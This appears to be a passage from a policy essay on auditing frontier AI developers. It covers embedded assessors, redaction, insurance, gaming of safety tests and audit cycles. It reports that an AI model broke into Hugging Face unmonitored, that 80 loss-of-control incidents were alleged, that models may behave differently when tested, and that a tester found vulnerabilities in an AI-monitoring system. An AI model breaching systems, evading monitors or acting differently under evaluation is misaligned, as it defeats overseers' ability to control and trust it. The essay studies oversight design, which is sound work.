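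A lottery needs enough auditors to choose between, and finding them is difficult. If only two organisations can test a model for biological risks, and one has just hired from the developer, a random draw achieves little. Developers also have reason to worry about giving secrets to an auditor chosen by lottery. A fund could run separate draws for each speciality and let a developer reject one candidate for a stated conflict of interest. Politics may be the larger obstacle. In 2010 the US Congress passed a provision to have a board assign rating agencies to complex securities, unless the Securities and Exchange Commission found a better system. The Commission studied the idea but never put it in place.

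An insurer has its own money at stake, which gives it a reason to audit. Suppose the law requires our $3 billion developer to carry $2 billion of cover. The insurer's expected yearly payout is $20 million if the developer is careful and $40 million if it skimps, so a $2 million audit is easily worth buying. If the insurer can tell the difference and charges accordingly, care saves the developer $20 million in premiums on top of the $30 million it already saves in expected damages. The $50 million total exceeds the $40 million cost of safety effort, so the developer no longer gains by skimping.

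If the insurer's audits have the usual error rates, care reduces the average premium by only $10 million, which is just enough to remove the temptation to skimp on it. If the audits are any less accurate, some temptation remains. The result also reverses if the law caps the developer's liability at the insured amount, a concession that companies often want in exchange for compulsory cover. The developer then no longer risks its own $3 billion, so care saves it only $10 million and the temptation rises to $30 million.

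The historical record fits these conditions fairly well. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, insured and inspected boilers, which exploded often enough for inspectors to learn the causes. American nuclear operators must each contribute to a shared insurance pool after a serious accident at any operator's reactor, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. Their mutual insurer also considers safety ratings from an industry inspection body. Many cyber insurers, by contrast, long relied on short questionnaires and competed for customers, then became much stricter after heavy ransomware losses around 2020. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz have argued that insurers reduce risk less often than enthusiasts suppose, partly because an insurer that pays to discover what makes customers safer can't stop rivals from using the knowledge.

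Compulsory insurance would be a useful addition to audits if the developer kept its own liability, but it is a poor substitute for them. Catastrophic AI risk looks more like the risk of a nuclear accident than of a boiler explosion, since insurers would see too few losses to learn from them. Even a careless developer gets through 98% of years without a catastrophe, so an insurer could underprice the risk and look successful for decades. A $2 billion policy would also cover only 4% of a $50 billion catastrophe.

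A public inspectorate has no clients to lose, and the law can give its inspectors powers to enter premises, demand documents and use classified information. The US nuclear regulator stations resident inspectors at power plants, and bank supervisors work inside the largest banks. Government pays too little to hire people who understand frontier models, and those it does hire may hope to work for a developer later. But an inspectorate for five companies needs only dozens of specialists, and a legislature could pay them outside the normal scale. Inspectors can also come to share the industry's point of view over time.

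For now, I think the best combination is privately funded audits and a public inspectorate that rechecks a sample of them. The rechecks give government the independent knowledge that vigilant incentives depend on, without requiring it to do every audit.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much the auditors rely on the developer's word. At AAL-1, the lowest level, auditors depend heavily on information from the company, and their assessment is mostly limited to a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, accept fewer statements unchecked and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues treat AAL-1 as the best practice as of January 2026, recommend AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers, and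 consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

The levels are useful because a pass can mean very different things. An honest audit at AAL-1 may still fail to detect that a developer hid its worst test results. In the deterrence condition, a higher level means a higher detection rate, at least for developers that would lie.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that developers can't shop for favourable terms, and observe cooling-off periods when staff move between developers and auditors. Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and would presumably get more work if developers adopted its recommendations. Those recommendations mostly restrict auditors, however, which makes this conflict of interest less worrying.

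### Evaluators inside the companies

An **embedded assessor** is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside a developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) traces the practice to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. That summer, staff from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

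On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. The terms that followed differ a good deal:

| Assessor and developer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access close to that of the company's risk assessors | No veto; narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question |
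| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, records and employees | OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

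Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company lets evaluators see evidence and report their conclusions because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, some of which would help rivals or attackers. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

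OpenAI's older contracts gave it a veto over what assessors published. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company explained that it reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It also offered to pay all assessors regardless of their results, though some declined.

The four agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November 2026, are less restrictive but fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the participating Transluce staff and decides whether to grant further requests, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Another assessor,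 Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reasonably compares this to contract work, but credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing capable assessors.

Critics have focused on whom the assessors may talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, objecting that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones, whose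 publisher has sued OpenAI, argues in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of its scope.

An unpaid assessor can still lose future access to a developer's models. Transluce is taking no money for its pilot, but it hopes to do a broader assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI can decline. In the honesty condition, B is then the value of future access instead of future fees. That access could be worth more than a fee to a small research group whose reputation depends on seeing the newest models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, raises this objection to METR, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

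METR's behaviour so far is some evidence against the strongest version of that charge. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A captured assessor would have had little reason to publish the second finding.

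### Redaction, delay and the assessor's word

A developer's right to redact an audit report can matter as much as a veto over it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, stated that redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

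Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the October redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He also said the assessment was separate from the new embedded arrangement, so it doesn't test the narrower redaction rights Anthropic has since granted.

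His argument is plausible, but outsiders can't evaluate it. When evidence is redacted, readers can't check it and have to trust METR's account. The right to say that a redaction affected the conclusions helps, because readers then know when something important is missing. A regulator with security clearance could read the full version, which would protect the secrets without leaving METR as the only outside judge. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but no public body is guaranteed a copy.

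Rules should also limit how long a developer can delay publication of an auditor's findings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers commonly give companies a fixed period to repair a fault, and the same approach makes sense here, because a developer that could keep extending the period could block publication indefinitely. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months, with a narrow right to redact and with editorial control held by the evaluator.

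The risk of being sued also gives a developer a reason to control assessors' reports. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If an assessor hired by a developer found another such incident, the state could use the finding as evidence. The developer will therefore want fewer findings or more redactions, unless the law reduces the penalty for problems found by assessors the developer invited.

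### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors get much of their information from employees, so their work depends on whether employees feel safe talking to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report from the NPR network, says two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. All three alleged that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers.

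Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites 'significant breach of trust'* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied doing.

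OpenAI gave a different account in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' public letter described. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it remained committed to outside assessors. OpenAI published no details of the violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right, and the researchers may have both raised safety concerns and mishandled sensitive information.

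The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. In the earlier example, ten employees each had a 5% chance of speaking up, which gave a 40% chance of discovery. If the dismissals make staff more cautious and each one's chance of speaking up falls to 2%, the chance of discovery falls to 18%. This would hurt an honest company too, because its assessors would find fewer faults and its clean reports would be worth less.

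The November agreements offer partial protection at most. Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse lightly but doesn't protect the employee who raised the matter. SB 53's whistleblower provisions cover reports to public authorities and certain people inside the company, and a private assessor appears to be neither. To make embedded assessors effective, a legislature could extend the same protection to anyone who answers an assessor's questions in good faith, and let assessors interview staff without telling the developer whom they chose.

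## Effort aimed at the measure instead of at safety

Even an honest auditor can report only what it can measure, and a developer that knows what the auditor measures can concentrate on that. Suppose a law requires models to refuse at least 90% of a published list of 500 dangerous requests, and a developer's model refuses 70%. Training the model on those 500 requests until it refuses nearly all of them would take less work than making it safer in general. The model could then pass the audit and still answer many of the same requests when someone changes the wording.

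**Gaming** is spending effort on raising a safety score instead of on making the model safer. A regulator can often detect it by measuring the same thing in a new way. If the model now refuses 98% of the published requests but only 72% of 500 new ones on the same subjects, almost none of the improvement carried over to the new requests.

Gaming differs from lying, because the model does refuse 98% of the list. It also differs from honest specialisation. A developer whose model is strong in biology may spend most of its effort on biological risks, but it would do so even if nobody audited it. A developer can also meet a badly chosen standard without gaming it, as bicycle makers do when they test their brakes only with a 150-pound rider.

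Schools provide examples of both lying and gaming. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* describes research on teachers who lied by changing their students' answer sheets. Figlio (2005), in *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, studied 41,803 incidents in which schools suspended two students. Schools always punished low-scoring students more harshly than high-scoring ones, but the gap grew around the annual tests, and only in the tested grades. The schools apparently gamed the tests by keeping weak students away, without falsifying any scores. A ban on false statements, like the one in SB 53, would cover the changed answer sheets but not the suspensions.

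### Dividing ten units of effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard theory of this problem. It models a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, teachers paid according to test scores may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing.

Suppose a developer has ten units of safety effort to divide between two kinds of work. An audit measures the first kind, such as running a required list of tests, but not the second, such as following up strange answers or looking for dangers nobody has listed. For its own reasons, the developer values the first unit of either kind at $10 million, the second at $9 million, and so on down to $1 million for the tenth. The harm prevented is $4 million times the units of measured work times the units of unmeasured work, so neither kind prevents any harm without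 the other.

The regulator now rewards each unit of measured work, perhaps through lower fines:

| Reward per measured unit | Measured work | Unmeasured work | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | $100 million |
| $2 million | 6 | 4 | $96 million |
| $6 million | 8 | 2 | $64 million |
| $10 million | 10 | 0 | zero |

The developer's audit score doubles while the public loses all its protection.

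The effect is more abrupt in Holmstrom and Milgrom's main model, where the worker doesn't care how their time is split between tasks. Even a tiny bonus for the measured task then draws all effort away from the unmeasured one. They prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus. This may explain why homeowners who remodel seldom offer the builder a bonus for finishing on time. Homeowners can't easily measure care and attention, and a builder in a hurry would skimp on both.

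A fixed wage works only if the worker will do a reasonable amount without a bonus, which is doubtful for a developer that gains by skimping. Suppose that without a reward our developer would do one unit of each kind of work, preventing $4 million of harm. If a strong reward gets it to do six units of measured work and still one of unmeasured work, it prevents $24 million of harm. The reward is worthwhile because it mostly produces new effort instead of moving effort from unmeasured work to measured work.

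Measured work can also make unmeasured work easier. Staff who keep full transcripts of every test will notice strange answers more easily, so rewarding them for keeping transcripts could increase both kinds of effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best reward for measured work is larger in such cases. A regulator should therefore be more willing to reward such record-keeping than form-filling that takes up testers' time.

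The regulator could also use a broad review without a score, in which experienced reviewers look at everything the developer does and reach one overall judgment. If measured and unmeasured work affect that judgment equally, the developer has no reason to move effort between them. But the reviewers must be able to recognise good unmeasured work. Their judgment will also be less consistent than a score and harder to defend in court, so the regulator may be able to attach only mild consequences to it.

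### Setting the pass mark when developers can fake results

In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) ask what test a regulator should use when it knows that people can secretly manipulate the test's inputs. In their model, larger manipulations cost more.

Suppose models have a true safety score from 0 to 100, and the regulator wants to approve those at 40 or above. Approval is worth $30 million to a developer, and inflating the measured score costs $1 million per point. With a pass mark of 40, a developer whose model is at 20 would pay $20 million to fake a pass. If the regulator raises the pass mark to 70, faking a pass for a model below 40 costs more than $30 million, so its developer gives up. A developer whose model is at 50 still pays $20 million and passes. The test then approves every model at 40 or above and no others, although developers of models between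 40 and 70 pass only by inflating their scores.

Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that the best test has to encourage falsification by developers of acceptable models, which they call productive falsification. The drawback is that these developers waste up to $30 million each on it.

When faking is cheaper, raising the pass mark isn't enough. At $0.4 million per point, a developer could raise an AI model's score from 39 to a perfect 100 for $24.4 million. The best test in the model gives such a developer a 19% chance of approval if it doesn't fake, which makes honesty as profitable as cheating. A regulator might tolerate this for cars that pollute slightly too much, but it could hardly defend a test that randomly approves some AI models it considers dangerous.

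If faking is cheaper still, the best test also rejects some acceptable models. If faking costs nothing, the test is useless unless the regulator can detect it. Detection therefore helps most when faking is cheap, because the regulator can discount a good score according to how much faking it finds. For AI, this suggests paying to check how developers obtained their results before paying for more elaborate tests.

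### Publishing or hiding the questions

Keeping a test secret can lead developers to give up, though a secret test seems harder to game than a published one. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares the choice between secrecy and publication to deciding whether to tell drivers where the police are.

Suppose there are ten areas of risk, the regulator can test two of them, and a developer pays $20 million for each tested area it has neglected. If the regulator announces the two areas, the developer works on those and ignores the other eight. If the regulator keeps them secret, neglecting an area costs the developer $4 million on average, because each area has a 20% chance of being tested. When the work costs $3 million per area, the developer responds to secrecy by covering all ten. When the work costs $6 million per area, the developer covers none under secrecy,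 so announcing the areas is better because the developer still covers those two.

Lazear similarly concludes that an announcement works better for those who find the standard hard to meet, and a vaguer standard for the more able. The leading AI developers have money and skilled staff, so secrecy probably works better for them than for a small company. Secrecy also works better when the penalty is larger. With a penalty of $40 million per neglected area, the developer in the example would cover all ten areas even if the work cost $6 million each.

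A regulator can publish the ten areas without revealing which two it will test or what it will ask. Developers then know what they have to work on but can't prepare for particular questions.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test, which followed a published driving pattern. The software kept emissions low during the test but cut back the emissions controls on the road, where the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. In 2014, engineers made the software better at detecting a test by having it check the angle of the steering wheel.

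Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by testing cars on the road and published their results in March 2014, but Volkswagen did not admit using the software until September 2015. The company also lied to regulators, so this was fraud as well as gaming. The Los Angeles Times (2017) put the company's total cost at about $21 billion, including repairing and buying back cars.

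Even a loss that large may not deter a company that expects to get away with cheating. If Volkswagen had estimated a 2% chance of being caught, its expected cost would have been only $420 million. The settlement required the company to test its cars on the road, with the same type of portable equipment used to catch it.

### Cleaner air every sixth day

Unlike Volkswagen's software, which had to detect when a test was happening, American cities could look up the test dates. The Environmental Protection Agency lets many air-quality monitors run only one day in six and publishes the schedule a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these monitors on days when they were on and days when they were off.

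Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had been good. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared where the agency retired a monitor. On monitored days, cities were also 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to pollute less.

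This is strong evidence of gaming, because the weather doesn't follow a six-day calendar. But the average effect was small, and it seems to have come from extra cuts on monitored days instead of extra pollution on other days. Monitoring every day would have prevented the gaming, but it cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for one day in six. For the roughly 600 sites on that schedule, daily monitoring would have added about $12 million a year.

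A local authority may also be able to switch off its monitor. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and identified 14 metropolitan areas with suspicious clusters. The AI equivalent would be cancelling a safety test when early results look bad.

### China's automatic monitors

Until about 2012, local officials in China collected air-pollution readings and sent them to the central government, which judged the officials partly on those readings. The government then connected the monitors to a network that transmitted the data automatically. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares readings from just before and after the change at 654 stations in 123 cities.

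Reported levels of PM10, small particles in the air, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Satellite data showed no such jump, and the method of measuring PM10 hadn't changed, so officials had probably been under-reporting. In an earlier version of the study, Greenstone and colleagues estimated the effect separately for 74 cities and found significant under-reporting in 33. The whole system, which also measured other pollutants for the first time, was expected to cost more than 2 billion yuan.

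Better measurement reduced false reporting, but officials found other ways to improve their numbers. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, found that pollution near the monitors fell by 3.2% after automation compared with areas farther away. HKUST's summary of that research, *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025), reports that the clean-up was within 3 kilometres of the monitors and that the effect on whole cities was small and statistically insignificant.

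Some officials also interfered with the equipment by spraying water near the sensors or, in Xi'an, stuffing cotton or gauze into them. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to private firms that it chose and paid directly. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then began giving other government contracts to the firm that ran their monitors. After such a contract, reported pollution fell but satellite readings didn't. By a rough calculation, this undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities where it happened.

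An AI regulator that pays auditors from a central fund would also need to stop developers from hiring the same auditors for other work.

### Leaderboards and public benchmarks in AI

The best-documented cases of gaming in AI concern capability, where developers want high scores. LMArena ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation, which came second. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena later added it. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer.

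*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper by researchers at the AI developer Cohere and several universities, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. LMArena disputed some of the paper's other conclusions. Choosing the best of many results can mislead people even when every result is genuine. If 27 equally good models each get a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high.

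Public benchmarks can also leak into training data accidentally. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the solutions from memory. Leaks don't always affect scores much. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems to match a popular school mathematics benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models did about as well on both sets.

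There is no comparable public case of a developer training a model on a regulator's safety test to pass it. Regulators have hardly begun to set such tests, so developers may simply have lacked the opportunity. Models may also behave differently during tests, whether or not their developer intends it.

### Short tests

A developer usually wants a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities, so it can game the test by not trying very hard to draw those capabilities out. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, down from months. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. METR, which evaluated OpenAI's o3 model that month, warned that it had tested the model for a relatively short time with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have drawn out better performance.

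These accounts document short tests, but they don't establish that OpenAI wanted the tests to find few problems. A company in a race might cut testing just to save time. The effect on safety is the same, but the remedy may differ. A minimum testing period would help if the company is rushing, but it would do little if testers avoid looking where problems are likely.

OpenAI has also done the kind of testing that our hypothetical developer skipped. Before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what someone with bad intentions could achieve.

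### Staying just under a threshold

A law that applies only above a fixed amount of training compute gives developers a reason to stay just below that amount. Suppose a developer could train a model with either 1.05 × 10^26 operations, slightly above California's threshold, or 0.99 × 10^26. If the larger model would earn an extra $4 million but complying with the law would cost $15 million, the developer trains the smaller one. The smaller model is almost as dangerous, but the developer doesn't have to make the law's disclosures about it.

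Companies respond to thresholds like this in other industries. Some American car taxes change in steps according to fuel economy, and far more models fall just on the favourable side of a step than chance would explain. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful AI chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at 400. This was legal, and a year later the government removed the data-rate limit from its definition of restricted chips so that the rule covered the new chip too.

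No public evidence shows a frontier developer holding back computing power or revenue to escape the laws of 2025 and 2026. A drop in training compute wouldn't prove it, because developers can have other reasons to use less. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but attributed this to a change in training methods. The largest developers are too far above the thresholds to gain much by shrinking. A company with revenue near the $500 million threshold has more reason to hold back, but it couldn't escape SB 53 by splitting in two, because the law counts affiliates' revenue.

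A regulator could reduce the temptation by phasing in duties. If crossing the line in the example added only $3 million of costs, the developer would train the larger model. However, the law would be more complicated and would apply to some companies with little to disclose.

### Safety claims without safety work

A developer can also claim credit for safety when its model has only become more capable. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper led by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, found that scores on many safety benchmarks were closely correlated with models' general ability. For instance, a model that knows more facts will usually do better on a test of truthfulness, even if nobody has tried to make it more honest.

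It would be fairer to compare a new model with others of similar ability. If those models average 80 on the truthfulness test and the new model scores 81, the developer's safety work might deserve credit for one point, even if its previous model scored 65. Developers that report the full 16-point gain may sincerely believe it reflects their safety work, so such a misleading claim isn't proof of gaming.

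Documents can also look thorough without containing much about safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Of these, 99.6% had a model card (a document describing the model), and 75.2% had information specifically about safety. But the safety sections often relied on general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how anyone had tested the model. Many of these developers had no legal duty to say more, so this is better evidence of carelessness than of gaming. Still, a regulator who only checked for a safety section would pass three quarters of the models while learning very little about their safety.

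### The cost of harder-to-game rules

Hidden tests are the obvious remedy for training on the questions. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has more than 24,000 prompts per language for its general safety benchmark and divides them into a public practice set and a private official set. A newer benchmark uses prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) withholds the exact prompts from the public, partly so that developers can't train on them, but authorised auditors and trusted researchers can review the evidence. The paper also recommends reading safety scores alongside capability scores, because a system that does nothing would look perfectly safe.

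Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the test. The questions also have to be replaced, because when a regulator tests a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can record every question and train the next model on them. Suppose a test needs 1,000 questions, experts charge $500 to write each one, and the regulator replaces the whole set four times a year. That costs $2 million a year, as much as a full audit of one developer. Using the same questions to test all five frontier developers would reduce the cost to $400,000 per developer.

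Checking at random times deals with developers that are careful only when they expect a check. The cheapest way is for an auditor to buy access to the released model anonymously, as an ordinary customer, and repeat the tests from the developer's report. Researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests in roughly this way, and it would reveal a developer that had submitted a special version for testing. But auditors can't buy access to models that the developer uses only internally, and surprise visits to the teams using those models would interrupt their work.

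Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) show in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that random bursts of intense policing can be part of the best strategy. Suppose care costs a developer $6 million a year, and failing a check costs $20 million. A regulator that only has the budget to check 20% of the time deters nobody, because the expected penalty is $4 million. If it picks half the years at random, announces them and checks 40% of the time in those years, the expected penalty rises to $8 million and developers are careful in those years. For catastrophic risks, a regulator should prefer to fund steady checks at the higher rate, because being careful in only half the years leaves a lot of risk.

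Internal records are the best defence against developers choosing which results to show. If developers had to log every test before running it, an auditor would see all 27 versions instead of the best one, as well as any tests the developer stopped early. But records contain secrets that rivals could use, and auditors need enough access to know that the log is complete. Staff may also write less down if they expect a regulator to read every awkward remark. To limit this, the regulator could penalise missing records more heavily than bad results.

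Auditing the process as well as the results would help with half-hearted testing. But it takes weeks of skilled work, and it turns some unmeasured effort into measured effort, which developers can then game. For example, if auditors count how many strange answers the staff followed up, staff can follow up dozens of trivial ones. Auditors would do better to pick a few strange answers themselves and ask the testers what they did about each one.

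## Whether the rules hold up over repeated rounds

Developers learn how a regulator behaves, and the regulator learns how they respond, so a rule that works in its first year may fail in its fifth. People call a rule "stable" for at least three different reasons:

- It is an **equilibrium** if neither the developer nor the regulator can gain by changing its behaviour while the other carries on as before.
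- It is **self-correcting** if behaviour returns to that equilibrium after a disturbance, such as a year in which the regulator loses its audit budget.
- It is **credible** if the regulator still wants to carry out its threats when the time comes.

Suppose a regulator can detect skimping on safety at no cost and threatens to shut down any developer that skimps for a year. Every developer is careful, the regulator never has to act, and neither side can gain by changing, so the rule is an equilibrium. But the threat may not be credible. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), President Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development because China could get ahead. An official who agreed with him would hesitate to close a leading American developer for a year, and a developer that knew this could skimp and expect a milder penalty.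 Shorter penalties, such as the controls that made Anthropic withdraw two models for part of June 2026, are more credible.

In the inspection game, when the regulator audits 25% of the time and the developer skimps 12.5% of the time, neither can gain by changing and the regulator is willing to carry out the audits. But behaviour may not return to those rates after a disturbance.

A rule can also be stable in every sense but useless. If an audit costs more than the regulator values detecting low safety effort, the regulator never audits, developers always skimp on safety, and nobody has a reason to change.

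### Cycles of auditing and skimping

Suppose a budget cut reduces the audit rate in the inspection game to 15%. For each percentage point the audit rate is below 25%, the developer becomes half a point more likely to skimp the next year. After seeing how much skimping there is, the regulator raises its audit rate by two points for each point of skimping above 12.5%. The developer becomes less likely to skimp when the audit rate is above 25%, and the regulator audits less when skimping is below 12.5%.

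| Year | Chance that the developer skimps | Audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 15% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 25% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 35% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 35% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 15% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 15% |

Year 6 is the same as year 0, so the cycle repeats. If the regulator learned about skimping a year late, the swings would grow, and the audit rate would reach 65% by year 4. Such cycles occur when each side reacts only to the other's recent behaviour.

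The cycle does no extra harm on average in this example, because skimping still averages 12.5%. But it can mislead anyone who evaluates the rule. Audits are more common when skimping is higher, so a simple comparison would suggest that audits cause skimping. A legislature that looked only at year 5 would see few audits and little skimping, and might cut the budget again.

Habits damp the cycle. If the developer's staff drifted back to their usual procedures, so that half of any change in skimping disappeared each year, the audit rate would be within about one percentage point of 25% by year 4. Long memories also help. Koichi Miyasawa proved in 1961 that in any game with two players and two choices each, average behaviour settles down if each player responds to the other's whole record.

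A regulator that can bind itself to a fixed audit rate removes the cycle, but how quickly the developer stops skimping depends on the rate. At 26%, the developer in this example would cut its skimping by only half a point a year and take 25 years to stop, whereas at 50% it would stop within a year. A rate well above the threshold therefore works faster, and it also protects the regulator if it has misjudged the developer's temptation to skimp.

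OpenAI's monitoring of its own models looks like the upward part of such a cycle. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had underestimated the abilities of the model that broke into Hugging Face, and so wasn't monitoring it. By August 2026, OpenAI required monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which took about 20% extra computing. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that monitoring covered all internal use of models with tools. Four months is too short to tell whether the company will keep this up after several years without an incident. A yearly audit could record the percentage of extra computing used for monitoring.

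### When good results raise next year's standard

A regulator that learns from each year's results may discourage developers from achieving good results. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole analysed this ratchet effect in 1985. In their model, a planner doesn't know how productive a firm is and can't commit to keeping the firm's targets unchanged after seeing its output. A productive firm may therefore produce less than it could in the first year, because good results would bring harder targets in the second.

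A developer that finds a cheap way to test thoroughly has the same reason to hide it. Suppose that testing more than the law requires would earn the developer an extra $15 million a year, after costs, from cautious customers. Once the regulator notices, it raises the legal standard, which ends this advantage and costs the developer $20 million a year. The regulator would learn of the method after five years even if the developer hid it. If the regulator reviews the standard every year, using the method openly earns the developer $15 million in the first year and costs it $80 million over the next four, so the developer hides it.

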